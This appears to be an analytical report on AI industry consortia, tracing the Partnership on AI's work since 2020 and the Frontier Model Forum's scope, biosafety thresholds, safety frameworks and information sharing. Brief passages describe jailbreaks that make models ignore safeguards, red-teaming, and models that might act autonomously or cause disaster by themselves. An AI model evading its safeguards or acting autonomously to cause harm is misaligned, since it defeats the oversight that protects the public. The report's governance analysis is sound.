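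On 8 June 2020, during nationwide protests against police violence, IBM told Congress that it had left the general-purpose facial recognition business, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use, as Vanian (2020) reported in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*. On 11 June Microsoft promised not to sell to US police until a national law governed the technology. The promise had little immediate effect on its sales, as its president, Brad Smith, said it was not supplying any US police department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021.

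There is no sign that the Partnership had much to do with this. Access Now attributed Amazon's decision to years of pressure from civil society groups, investors and other advocates. Between 2 and 23 June the Partnership published a statement on racism, design principles for labelling manipulated media and a post about an inclusive economy, but nothing on facial recognition. Another member, the Association for Computing Machinery, acted on its own on 30 June, when its US policy committee called for an immediate suspension of any use of the technology likely to harm established rights, according to AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020).

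The Partnership did take a stand on racial bias elsewhere. In April 2020 it had opposed using PATTERN, a government tool that predicts rearrest, to help choose which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. An earlier version had rated 7 per cent of African American men as minimum risk, compared with 30 per cent of white men. In its annual report for 2020, the Partnership described this work under the heading "Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse" but did not mention the facial recognition guide.

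### Access Now resigns

Access Now had been a member for about a year. When it joined, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and called for a balanced mix of business and civil society representatives. It also warned that ethical principles were not enough without binding safeguards. The Partnership had never offered enforcement. In 2019 Lyons told VentureBeat that companies would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped to set.

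In its resignation letter of October 2020, Access Now complained that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It gave no examples, and the membership figures do not show a decline. By the Partnership's count for 2020, 52 of its 98 members were non-profits and 17 were companies. But a majority of the membership does not guarantee non-profits a majority of the influence. According to the Partnership's later *Transparency and Governance* page, even board directors do not decide what individual projects conclude. This protects staff from company executives, but it also means that a non-profit can attend every workshop and have no vote on the result.

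Access Now also wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Lyons responded in VentureBeat that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years and that changing industry practice takes time. She pointed to Facebook's and Microsoft's participation in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots manipulated video. This is weak evidence because, according to Biometric Update, Facebook had created the contest. Biometric Update also thought the contest had yielded few if any useful insights. Lyons said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced companies too, but she declined to name them, so outsiders could not check her claim.

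The complaint about bans is the best supported. Access Now wrote that "radically differing views" among members had produced work that did not serve its priorities. It wanted human rights impact assessments and an outright ban on biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it accepted that the Partnership could not take the same positions. Lyons did not dispute that the Partnership had taken no stance. She said it decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and that it could still inform the debate and get the opposing sides to talk directly.

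In its letter, Access Now did not accuse anyone of bad faith or name a company that had blocked a text, and it said it had learned from being a member. It left partly because more governments were open to bans and it wanted to spend its time on them.

### Other departures

Baidu, the Partnership's only Chinese member, left in June 2020. According to IndiaAI, Baidu cited financial constraints and said it still shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing renewing its membership. IndiaAI linked the exit to tensions between China and the United States.

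Amnesty and UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, were on the Partnership's list of members in January 2020 but not on the one published in February 2021. Neither appears to have given a public reason. Seven companies, including Salesforce and PayPal, also disappeared between the two lists, so the absence of Amnesty and UNI doesn't show that they left in protest. In June 2021 Amnesty International (2021) joined Access Now and more than 170 other organisations in calling for a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which Amazon would have been unlikely to sign.

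The ACLU was still listed as a member of the Partnership in February 2021. It had campaigned against Amazon's sales while a member. Its membership also helped to legitimise the Partnership, whether or not it influenced the guide.

### Deadlock or capture

An organisation that wants broad agreement can publish only what its members agree on. On facial recognition, the Partnership's members could agree on definitions and questions, and it published those. Even moderate standards might have failed, because vendors could have objected to the cost and campaigners could have feared that standards would make the technology respectable, as the MIT researchers had feared with bail software.

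Vendors and campaigners in a consortium can both block a text, but a deadlock suits the vendors better because they can go on selling.

Deadlock is enough to explain why the Partnership did not call for a ban, but not why the error rates were missing, since including them required no agreement on policy. The Partnership could also have published a view despite the disagreement. In the bail report, it had described what most of its experts thought and left the remaining dispute open. After June 2020, the two sides were closer. A call for a national law, with no police sales until it passed, would have required nothing new of Microsoft. Campaigners might have rejected anything short of a ban, but in October the Partnership still had no position.

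Lyons's explanation that the Partnership picks its battles is partly convincing, since the ACLU and others were already campaigning. But she had also said that the Partnership looked for contributions no other institution could make, and a joint statement by the largest vendors and their fiercest critics would have been one.

No public document shows a company asking for a softer guide, but agenda capture does not require deliberate pressure. Staff who know that both Amazon and the ACLU must accept a text may well drop contested material before anyone objects, and a company is likely to contest material about what it sells. The firmer positions on bail and PATTERN fit this explanation, though three cases are too few to establish it.

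### Research on corporate power

Another gap in the Partnership's work is harder to attribute to deadlock. Lyons told VentureBeat that the Partnership had produced no research and formed no steering committee on AI's role in concentrating power in technology companies. A week earlier, a US House subcommittee had ended a 16-month investigation by concluding that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. It found that large technology companies had used AI and bought AI start-ups to extend their advantage. All four companies had been on the Partnership's board since its early days. The Partnership did have a new initiative on sharing AI's economic gains more widely.

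In her 2019 interview with VentureBeat, Lyons agreed that power was one of the central questions in AI ethics, if not the central one. She talked about the lack of diversity in the field, the gap in resources between companies and non-profits, and technology workers organising inside their firms, but not about monopoly.

The case for agenda capture is stronger here than for the silence on bans, because the Partnership could have paid an outside economist to study how control of data and computing power affects competition in AI. Such a study would have fitted its pillar on AI, labour and the economy, and its members would not have had to agree on a remedy. There are innocent explanations, though neither would have prevented the study. The Partnership, unlike Congress, could not compel companies to hand over documents, and lawyers may have been nervous about rivals discussing market power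 together.

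## The Partnership on AI since 2021: jobs, deepfakes and general-purpose models

Terah Lyons left the Partnership in January 2021, three months after Access Now did, and Rebecca Finlay became chief executive later that year. Under Finlay, the Partnership shifted its focus from software that courts and police buy to products its own members were starting to sell, such as image generators and chatbots. It mainly issued voluntary guidance on these products and seldom checked whether companies followed it.

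### How the programmes changed

The Partnership on AI's *Research, Publications & Initiatives*, a list of projects from about 2020, included the bail report and the facial recognition guide. It also included technical research such as SafeLife, a simulated world for testing whether an AI system can finish a task without damaging things around it. By 2022 the Partnership had five programmes, according to the MacArthur Foundation's grants page *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society*.

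The table shows the programmes as they appear in the Partnership's annual reports for 2023 (*Meeting the Moment*), 2024 (*Principles to Practice*) and 2025 (*Annual Report 2025*), and in the menu on its website in November 2026. Synthetic media is sound, images or video that AI has made or altered. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that companies can adapt to many uses.

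| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | Programme | Shared prosperity guidelines | Guidance on data workers | Report on workers and transparency | Programme |
| Media | Programme | Synthetic media framework | 16 case studies, elections group | Final case studies | Part of "AI & Human Connection" |
| Model safety | Programme | Foundation model guidance | Work on open models | Three reports on agents | Programme |
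| Fairness and inclusion | Two programmes | Task force, privacy paper | No section of its own | Two sets of guidelines | Not on the menu |
| Public policy | – | Steering committee, first forum | Comparison of eight policy frameworks | Governance toolkit | Programme |
| Philanthropy | – | – | Steering committee | – | Programme |
| AI in large businesses | – | – | – | Steering committee, report | Programme |

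The Partnership has worked on jobs, media and model safety throughout, though its media programme now also covers how chatbots affect people's relationships and mental health. Its work on policy, philanthropy and business use is new.

Fairness has lost more prominence than any other topic in the Partnership on AI's work. Earlier in 2026 the organisation's website listed a programme called "Inclusive Research & Design", but by November it no longer did. That change doesn't show that funding was cut, and staff may be doing the same work under another heading. The Partnership on AI also named fairness as one of five focus areas in its tax return for 2024. Still, none of the main outputs in the three annual reports deals with police or courts, and no programme is now devoted to algorithms that treat some groups worse than others.

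### Who paid, and on what terms

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end | Share from companies | Share from foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.6 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $6.6 million | $8.0 million | $8.1 million | – | – |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $8.0 million | $6.6 million | – | – |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million | 80% | 14% |
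| 2025 | – | – | – | 53% | 47% |

The totals come from the tax filings that ProPublica collects, and the shares from the Partnership's annual reports. The Partnership ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets fell by more than half. The remaining assets would cover about nine months of spending at the 2024 rate, so losing a large donor would hurt it much sooner than in 2018.

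The shares for 2024 may be wrong, because the annual report's revenue and spending charts show the same three percentages (80, 14 and 6). A rough check against the tax return supports the revenue chart: about 7 per cent of revenue came from rent, investments and other sources besides donations, close to the 6 per cent the chart labels "other". Programmes took 76 per cent of spending, rather than the 80 in the spending chart. If someone copied one chart from the other, the spending chart is probably the wrong one, and the foundations' share did more than triple in 2025.

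Partnership on AI's *Our Funding* page classes company money as general support, which is not tied to a topic, while foundations can fund either the whole organisation or a project with agreed outputs. MacArthur gave $750,000 for general operations in 2022 and the same amount in 2025. The Ford Foundation funded specific subjects. It gave $250,000 for the Partnership's work on jobs in October 2022 and the same amount two years later, as well as $550,000 between 2023 and 2025 for a programme on openness and transparency. In May 2026 Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund, for work on transparency and accountability.

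So the donors who openly chose topics were charities. The companies' gifts are untied but annual.

*Eyes Off My Data*, a 2023 white paper that the Partnership researched with Apple, was the clearest case of a research topic overlapping with a company's interests. It examined whether techniques that analyse data without exposing individuals could help make algorithms fairer. Apple had promoted such techniques for years, so it had reason to want the question studied. Its director of AI research, Jerremy Holland, became chair of the Partnership's board in 2023. The question was still worth studying, since members had often told the Partnership that unclear rules on demographic data kept them from dealing with bias.

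According to its governance page, the Partnership's bylaws require the board to be split evenly between companies and other organizations, as the founders promised in 2016. *Meeting the Moment* lists 14 directors, seven from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. The other seven include Brittany Smith of OpenAI, which the Partnership listed under "civil society" although OpenAI was by then selling access to ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts as a company, the split was eight to six.

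### Funders, events or staff

Events explain much of the timing of the Partnership's work. In 2024, with elections due in many countries, it set up a group to compare ways of handling AI in campaigns. It published its synthetic media framework three months after the release of ChatGPT, when interest in AI-generated content was very high. But its *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* page dates the start of its work on synthetic media to May 2019, so ChatGPT did not prompt that work.

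Ford did not create the work on jobs either. The shared prosperity project had been on the list since about 2020, and Ford made its first grant for it in 2022. At $125,000 a year, the grant equalled less than 2 per cent of the Partnership's spending.

Funders are a better explanation for the philanthropy programme. Its steering committee included people from Ford, the Surdna Foundation, the MetLife Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Foundations' share of the Partnership's revenue jumped the year after the programme started. The programme may have helped the Partnership raise money, although some of these foundations might have given anyway. The business programme also brings the Partnership closer to possible donors. A Salesforce executive sits on that programme's committee, and the Partnership announced a forum with JPMorganChase for February 2026 on its *Workstream* page.

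Staff changes probably mattered most for technical research, which depends on a few specialists. Carroll Wainwright, who worked on SafeLife, and Alice Xiang, who led the work on fairness, were among the Partnership's best-paid employees in 2020 but not in 2021. Research like SafeLife does not appear in the later annual reports. Ekaterina Klinova, the head of the jobs programme, was also absent from the list of best-paid employees after 2022, but that programme continued. Work on a subject seems more likely to continue after losing its leader if it has outside money and an established group of partners.

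### The shared prosperity guidelines

The Partnership published its *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* in June 2023, after more than three years of research. In the guidelines, it asks companies that build or use AI to assess how a system may affect the number and quality of jobs, and to give workers a say in how it is developed and used. They are also meant for unions and policymakers, and come with two tools for making the assessment.

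The assessment is voluntary, and nobody has to publish the result. The Partnership counted 13 endorsements of the guidelines. United for Respect, a workers' group, praised them as a way to tell whether a use of AI spreads prosperity or concentrates wealth. Lama Nachman of Intel, who was also on the Partnership's board, called them "a helpful resource". Neither endorsement mentions a product that a company changed, delayed or dropped.

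The Partnership's members have much to lose from a serious assessment of AI's effect on jobs. Many companies buy AI to spend less on labour, and such an assessment could result in advice against a sale. The Partnership deserves credit for taking up the subject, particularly after its silence in 2020 on corporate power. But sellers can skip the assessment or keep it private, so it puts little of their revenue at risk.

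The Partnership made more progress with an earlier, narrower project. In 2021 it published recommendations on data enrichment, the work of labelling data and rating a model's answers. Companies often buy this work from outside suppliers. According to *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first ten years, Google DeepMind adopted the recommendations in 2022. OpenAI then committed to them for its work on GPT-4 and later versions. In 2024 the Partnership added a template for companies to use with their suppliers.

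These commitments cover how companies treat the people who help build a model. They do not limit the model's effects on other people's jobs, which may be why companies found them easier to accept. The Partnership has not published an audit of working conditions at the suppliers, so outsiders have to rely on what DeepMind and OpenAI say.

### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership launched its framework for synthetic media in February 2023 with ten supporters: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Google, Meta and Microsoft joined later, according to Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers and is also a supporter. The framework eventually had 18 supporters.

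Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* sets out separate practices for those who build the tools, those who create content with them and those who distribute it. The practices cover the consent of people shown, harmful uses to avoid, and disclosure that AI made or changed the content. Direct disclosure is a label or other signal that the audience can see. Indirect disclosure is information in the file that software can read, such as a hidden watermark or a record of the file's origin.

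#### The C2PA standard and the election accord

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a separate group of technology and media companies, developed the best-known system for recording a file's origin. The Partnership traces the idea for C2PA to conversations at its 2019 members' meeting. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed provenance record to the file, showing where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. Software can later check the signature and detect whether anyone has changed the file without updating the record.

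The standard supplies a method, while the Partnership's framework covers when to disclose and what else a responsible company should do. Neither can stop someone from removing the record, for example by taking a screenshot. An image without a record may therefore still be real, and a caption can misdescribe the scene in an image whose record is valid.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, twenty technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They voluntarily promised to limit deceptive AI content about candidates and voting, partly by developing provenance tools and detecting fakes. Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok signed the accord and also support the Partnership's framework, so when one of them starts labelling AI content, it is hard to tell which effort led to the change.

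#### What the case studies show

The most concrete obligation that supporters of the framework accepted was to contribute a case study each year on how they had applied it. The Partnership stated that it would not audit or certify supporters. By 2025 it had published one case from each of the 18 supporters and one of its own. That year, it announced in *From Deepfakes to Disclosure* that it would soon stop collecting cases in their current format.

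Some of the cases describe changes to products. According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Celebrates 1 Year Anniversary of Synthetic Media Framework*, OpenAI wrote about building disclosure into every image DALL-E generates, and TikTok wrote about new policies on labelling AI content. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, described expanding its moderation. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media* covers a similar change on LinkedIn.

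Other cases are less about the supporter's own conduct. WITNESS analysed a social media account that used AI to show how children who disappeared under Argentina's military junta might look today. The purpose was sympathetic, but the account did not make clear that the pictures were synthetic, according to a summary on Partnership on AI's page *How Truepic used disclosures to help authenticate cultural heritage imagery*. Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating images, described a project with Microsoft to document more than 500 attacks in Ukraine.

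The companies chose their own examples, so the collection probably leans towards successes. The form they filled in, Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media Case Study* (2024), required them to describe their organisation and its role. A question about internal or external tensions over the policy or product was only "suggested", though it would have been the most likely to reveal what a company gave up.

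The Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) makes recommendations under seven themes and acknowledges that the cases behind them are a "limited sample". Claire Leibowicz, who runs the media programme, has long seen the case requirement as what sets the framework apart from a bare statement of principles. She has a point, because a company that has publicly described its labelling policy has given critics something to check.

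This effort has the best evidence of changed products among the four, but it lacks evidence that the framework caused the changes. Labelling also suits companies that sell image generators, because they can keep selling them while viewers get some useful information. A label helps the victim of a fake sexual image much less, because the image can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake.

### Guidance on foundation models

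In April 2023 the Partnership held a workshop on releasing foundation models safely. It published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that October, three months after the launch of the Frontier Model Forum. More than 50 organisations took part. Under the guidance, developers should identify and reduce risks when they build and release a model. The advice depends on the type of model and how the developer releases it.

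The method of release matters commercially. A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor users and withdraw access. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy and remove its safeguards. Publishing them also lets outside researchers study the model and makes the market less dependent on a few sellers.

Meta favoured open release at the time. Joelle Pineau, its vice-president for AI research and a vice-chair of the Partnership, called the guidance one of the most comprehensive frameworks for "an open approach". Esha Bhandari of the ACLU, who sat on the steering committee for the work, also praised it, and joined the Partnership's board in 2024. Support from both may mean that the Partnership found a fair balance, or that the guidance left each side free to continue as before. In 2024 the Partnership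 held a workshop on safeguards for open models with GitHub, a software platform that Microsoft owns.

Uptake was modest. The Partnership counted more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners in their own work. Earlier, Meta had cited the Partnership's advice on publishing research when it released its language model OPT-175B in 2022. A citation shows that someone at the company knew the advice, but the company may already have planned to release the model that way.

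In 2025 the Partnership published a progress report on how developers document the effects of their models after release. A later follow-up covered 13 providers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Smith reported for AIhub that more is now known about how people use the models and how they may affect jobs, but that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. The finding is useful, but it is awkward for the Partnership's members, who are better placed than anyone else to supply the missing information. It also shows that guidance can achieve little when companies decide for themselves what to disclose.

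### AI agents

The Partnership published three reports in 2025 on AI agents, which can book a flight, change a file or pay a bill without a person approving each step. An agent's mistake may take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until someone acts on it. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is about catching failures while an agent is still working. *AI Agents & Global Governance* and *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* deal with how governments and institutions should prepare for agents.

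The web version of Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* presents the Partnership's work on AI agents as a resource for technologists and policymakers. Unlike the synthetic media framework, this work has no list of signatories or required case studies. The report names no company that changed an agent because of the work, though it may be too early to expect one. Several Partnership members sell agents, so it is hard to explain the choice of subject as a way of sparing members from scrutiny.

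"The responsible AI field does not lack principles," Finlay said in a July 2026 announcement by the Partnership on AI. "What it lacks is proof." The Partnership plans an online Global AI Progress Hub, open to the public from spring 2027, where organisations will report what they have done. It also plans an annual report to assess whether those efforts worked. Because organisations will submit their own records, the report's reliability will depend largely on whether the assessors can demand evidence and publish failures. Some of the Partnership's members are helping to fund the work.

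### The AI Incident Database

The Partnership had already helped to create a public record of AI failures that did not depend on companies' own accounts. It launched this record, the AI Incident Database, in 2020, a year later than Lyons had hoped. The database gathers reports, mostly from the news media, and groups those about the same event into an incident. Readers can look up a failure and see which organisations were involved. The Partnership says the database holds more than 1,000 reports, several of which may describe the same incident.

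Several founders of the Partnership had reason to dislike the incident database. Its first incident concerns unsuitable videos on Google's YouTube Kids, and another concerns Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages in 2016. A consortium that existed only to protect its members' reputations would hardly have sponsored it. The harm to members was limited, however, because the database relied on public information. They did not have to hand over internal records of failures, which would have been far more valuable to researchers and more embarrassing to the companies.

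The database later moved to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a separate non-profit organisation. This does not necessarily mean that members wanted to be rid of it, and the Partnership still celebrates the launch in its ten-year timeline. The editors benefit from no longer working under a board that includes executives from companies in the database, but they have to find their own funding.

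## The Frontier Model Forum and the focus on weapons and cyberattacks

Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum admits only companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it on 26 July 2023. It works mainly on the dangers that AI will help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack, and it has done detailed work on both. None of its 18 issue briefs has discrimination, privacy, jobs or children in its title.

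### Members, board and money

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum still had these six members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). All six are American companies, and Elon Musk's xAI is not among them.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, have published guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, run safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. According to a 2024 version of its membership page, the Forum also required members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose "societal risks" and to support independent studies of their effects on society. The Forum has no working group on these risks.

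Each member appoints one director, according to a copy of the Forum's first tax return on Siviq, a website that republishes such filings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives the directors' jobs:

| Company | Director | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director, Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of global affairs |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Head of frontier policy and public affairs |
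| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI policy and governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of national security policy |

Four of the six work in policy or external affairs, and none has a research title. People in these jobs can commit their companies to an agreement, which scientists usually can't. But they manage relations with governments, so they have reason to think about which publications might invite regulation.

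There is no public sign that the founders set up the advisory board they promised at launch. Neither the annual report nor the tax return mentions any advisers. The Forum regularly meets with outside biosafety experts, but they advise on a subject the Forum has already chosen.

The Forum's revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, a third of what the Partnership on AI received in 2024. These totals are consistent with a flat membership fee of $500,000, paid by four members in the first year and six in the second, though the Forum has not published its rates. If members pay equal fees, no single company could take away most of the budget by leaving.

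In its first year, which ended in June 2024, the Forum spent $1.03 million, including about $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. Meserole started in October 2023, and the next employee arrived in March 2024.

On launch day, Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and its first tax return reported no more than $2,000 of in-house lobbying. But it responds to government consultations, and a well-timed technical comment can influence a rule without counting as lobbying.

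### How the scope narrowed

The founders of the Frontier Model Forum described much broader aims in their launch text, which Anthropic (2023) and others published, than the Forum now describes on its website. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials.

| Aim | July 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | "A wide range of potential risks" | Mainly significant risks to public safety and security, including CBRN and advanced cyber threats |
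| Good practice | Responsible development and release, and helping the public understand AI's impact | Safety and security practices, and support for standards |
| Research | Robustness, interpretability, human oversight, access for independent researchers and other topics | "The science of frontier AI safety and security" |
| Sharing knowledge | With governments, academics, civil society and companies, about "trust and safety risks" | With the same groups, about safety and security |
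| Beneficial uses | Climate change, early cancer detection and cyber defence | No separate aim |

At technology companies, "trust and safety" teams handle everyday abuse such as fraud, harassment and sexual exploitation. The launch text therefore covered harms to ordinary users, at least on paper. The current scope does not rule out those harms, since the Forum says only that it focuses "primarily" on public safety and security.

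Launch texts are usually broad, and this one came out before the Forum had a director or staff, so it would be unfair to treat every phrase as a broken promise. But the founders made one concrete commitment on research, which was to focus at first on a public library of tests for frontier models. The Forum has since published guidance on testing and helped pay for new tests through the AI Safety Fund. It is also preparing tools and datasets for private exchange because it considers them too sensitive to publish. Withholding a test about making viruses is reasonable, but keeping material private leaves outsiders with less than the founders first described.

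### What the Forum has published

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs by September 2026, five of which had biology in the title. The table sorts all 18 by main subject, judged from the titles.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| CBRN and cyber risks together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Security and cyber defence, including distillation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
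| Information sharing and incidents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| General methods, such as testing and safety policies | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| All briefs | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 18 |

Including the longer technical reports and other papers does not change the overall pattern much. Four of the five technical reports cover general methods, and one covers cyber risks. A research update covers nuclear security, and one of the Forum's five responses to government consultations concerns chemical and biological models.

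Titles are a crude measure of priorities. A general brief on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, could discuss discrimination without mentioning it in the title. The count also gives short and long briefs equal weight and leaves out private work. Some briefs, such as the one on measuring the computing power used in training, concern no particular harm. Still, a subject that appears in no title in three years is unlikely to be a priority.

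### The biosafety threshold

In May 2025 the Forum published *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief that compares four ways to decide when a model is dangerous enough in biology to need extra precautions. The first is to measure the computing power used in training, which is easy but a poor guide to danger. The second is to estimate the probability and severity of an attack, which is closer to what matters but very hard to do. Most members chose the third, which is based on what the model can do. Meta chose the fourth, in which it started from attack scenarios and assessed how much the model would help someone carry them out.

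The members' policies had converged on a threshold that the Forum calls "non-expert uplift". Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. A model meets the threshold if it helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon significantly more than their other resources would.

The agreement is looser than it sounds. This table shows the members' main thresholds in May 2025, with some details from a Forum report published in June.

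| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Online resources in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker with few resources | No baseline in the threshold itself |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
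| Microsoft | People at several skill levels, including experts | Current tools, including open models |
| OpenAI | People with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline, shown in the last column, can decide the result. Suppose 5 in 100 untrained people could complete a dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, 20 could do it with the tools available today, and 24 could do it with a new model. The success rate has risen by 19 percentage points since 2021, but by only 4 from today's level, which a developer might not consider significant. If five companies in turn released models that each added 4 points, the rate would double from 20 to 40 per cent, though no single increase would seem alarming. The Forum calls this "risk creep". Using an old baseline avoids it, but a company could then have to restrict a model that adds almost nothing to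 what attackers already have.

The Forum did not settle which baseline to use or how much uplift counts as significant. It advised developers to combine several kinds of evidence, such as exercises with biosafety experts and studies comparing novices with and without AI. It also cautioned that knowledge alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to closer assessment or stronger safeguards, but it does not prove that an attack is feasible.

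No member had to change its policy to fit the brief, because the Forum drew the consensus from policies that members had already published. The brief is useful mainly for its comparison, which shows outsiders that six similar-sounding promises use different standards. Agreeing on one standard was the harder task, and none of the Forum's later publications has a title indicating that members did so.

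### Frontier AI frameworks

The biosafety line is one part of a frontier AI framework, a company's written policy for handling the most severe risks from its models. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a technical report from June 2025, describes how these policies usually work:

1. Staff and outside experts work out how an attacker might use a model, or how the model might cause a disaster by itself.
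2. The company chooses a capability that would make such a disaster much easier.
3. It tests whether the model has that capability.
4. If so, it adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is still too high, it restricts or pauses release or further training.

This "if-then" design is attractive because a company can commit to costly safeguards before anyone knows whether it will need them. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to help make a virus can still agree on what to do if it can.

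The Forum gave itself generous credit when it wrote in its annual report that it had "played a key role in pioneering" these frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, credits itself with introducing the idea in 2023. A company first tried it that September, a month before Meserole joined the Forum. The Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain in November 2024, and has since added detail in reports on testing, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) also documented the known limits of members' safeguards, which a body concerned only with publicity would probably have left out.

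#### Take-up by companies, laws and standards

All six Forum members have a framework, and more than a dozen developers published one after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Few of these policies can be traced to the Forum. Its reports mostly survey what members already do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), for example, starts from the fact that every member's policy already treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. A match between a report and a company's policy therefore does not show which came first.

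Lawmakers have adopted the idea of a safety framework. California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one too. METR (2025) has combined both sets of rules with common features of companies' policies in a template that developers can fill in. The Forum defines frontier models by comparing their performance, whereas the laws use the amount of computation used in training. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), the threshold is 10²⁵ training operations in EU law and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

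The Forum's influence is easier to see in standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum urged the US standards agency to make clearer that the most advanced models need different testing from other AI. In 2026 INCITS, a US information technology standards body, began work on a framework for the "unique risks" of frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) quotes Meserole in support of the project and lists him as moderator of a conference session on it. The project focuses on public safety and security and gives cyber and biological threats as examples, which closely matches the Forum's scope.

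The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the companies' policies with standards from elsewhere and argues that each could be used to improve the other.

Compliance has not made the frameworks strict. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies, acknowledges in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that five developers published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached. But it concludes that the frameworks have "weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

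Competition is another weakness. The Forum reported in June 2025 that OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, provided this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic could reconsider its requirements in similar circumstances, and Google wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. These clauses are understandable, because a company that holds back alone may lose sales without making anyone safer. A consortium could help solve this problem by having its members commit to the same minimum. The Forum suggested that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the prevailing standard, but it left the question open. Competition law may have made the members cautious about going further. Three of the founders now reportedly plan a separate standards body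 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

### Sharing information between rivals

A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards may also work on others. If the company that discovers it keeps quiet, its rivals stay exposed. In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to pass such information to each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories:

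- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. They include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details about who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

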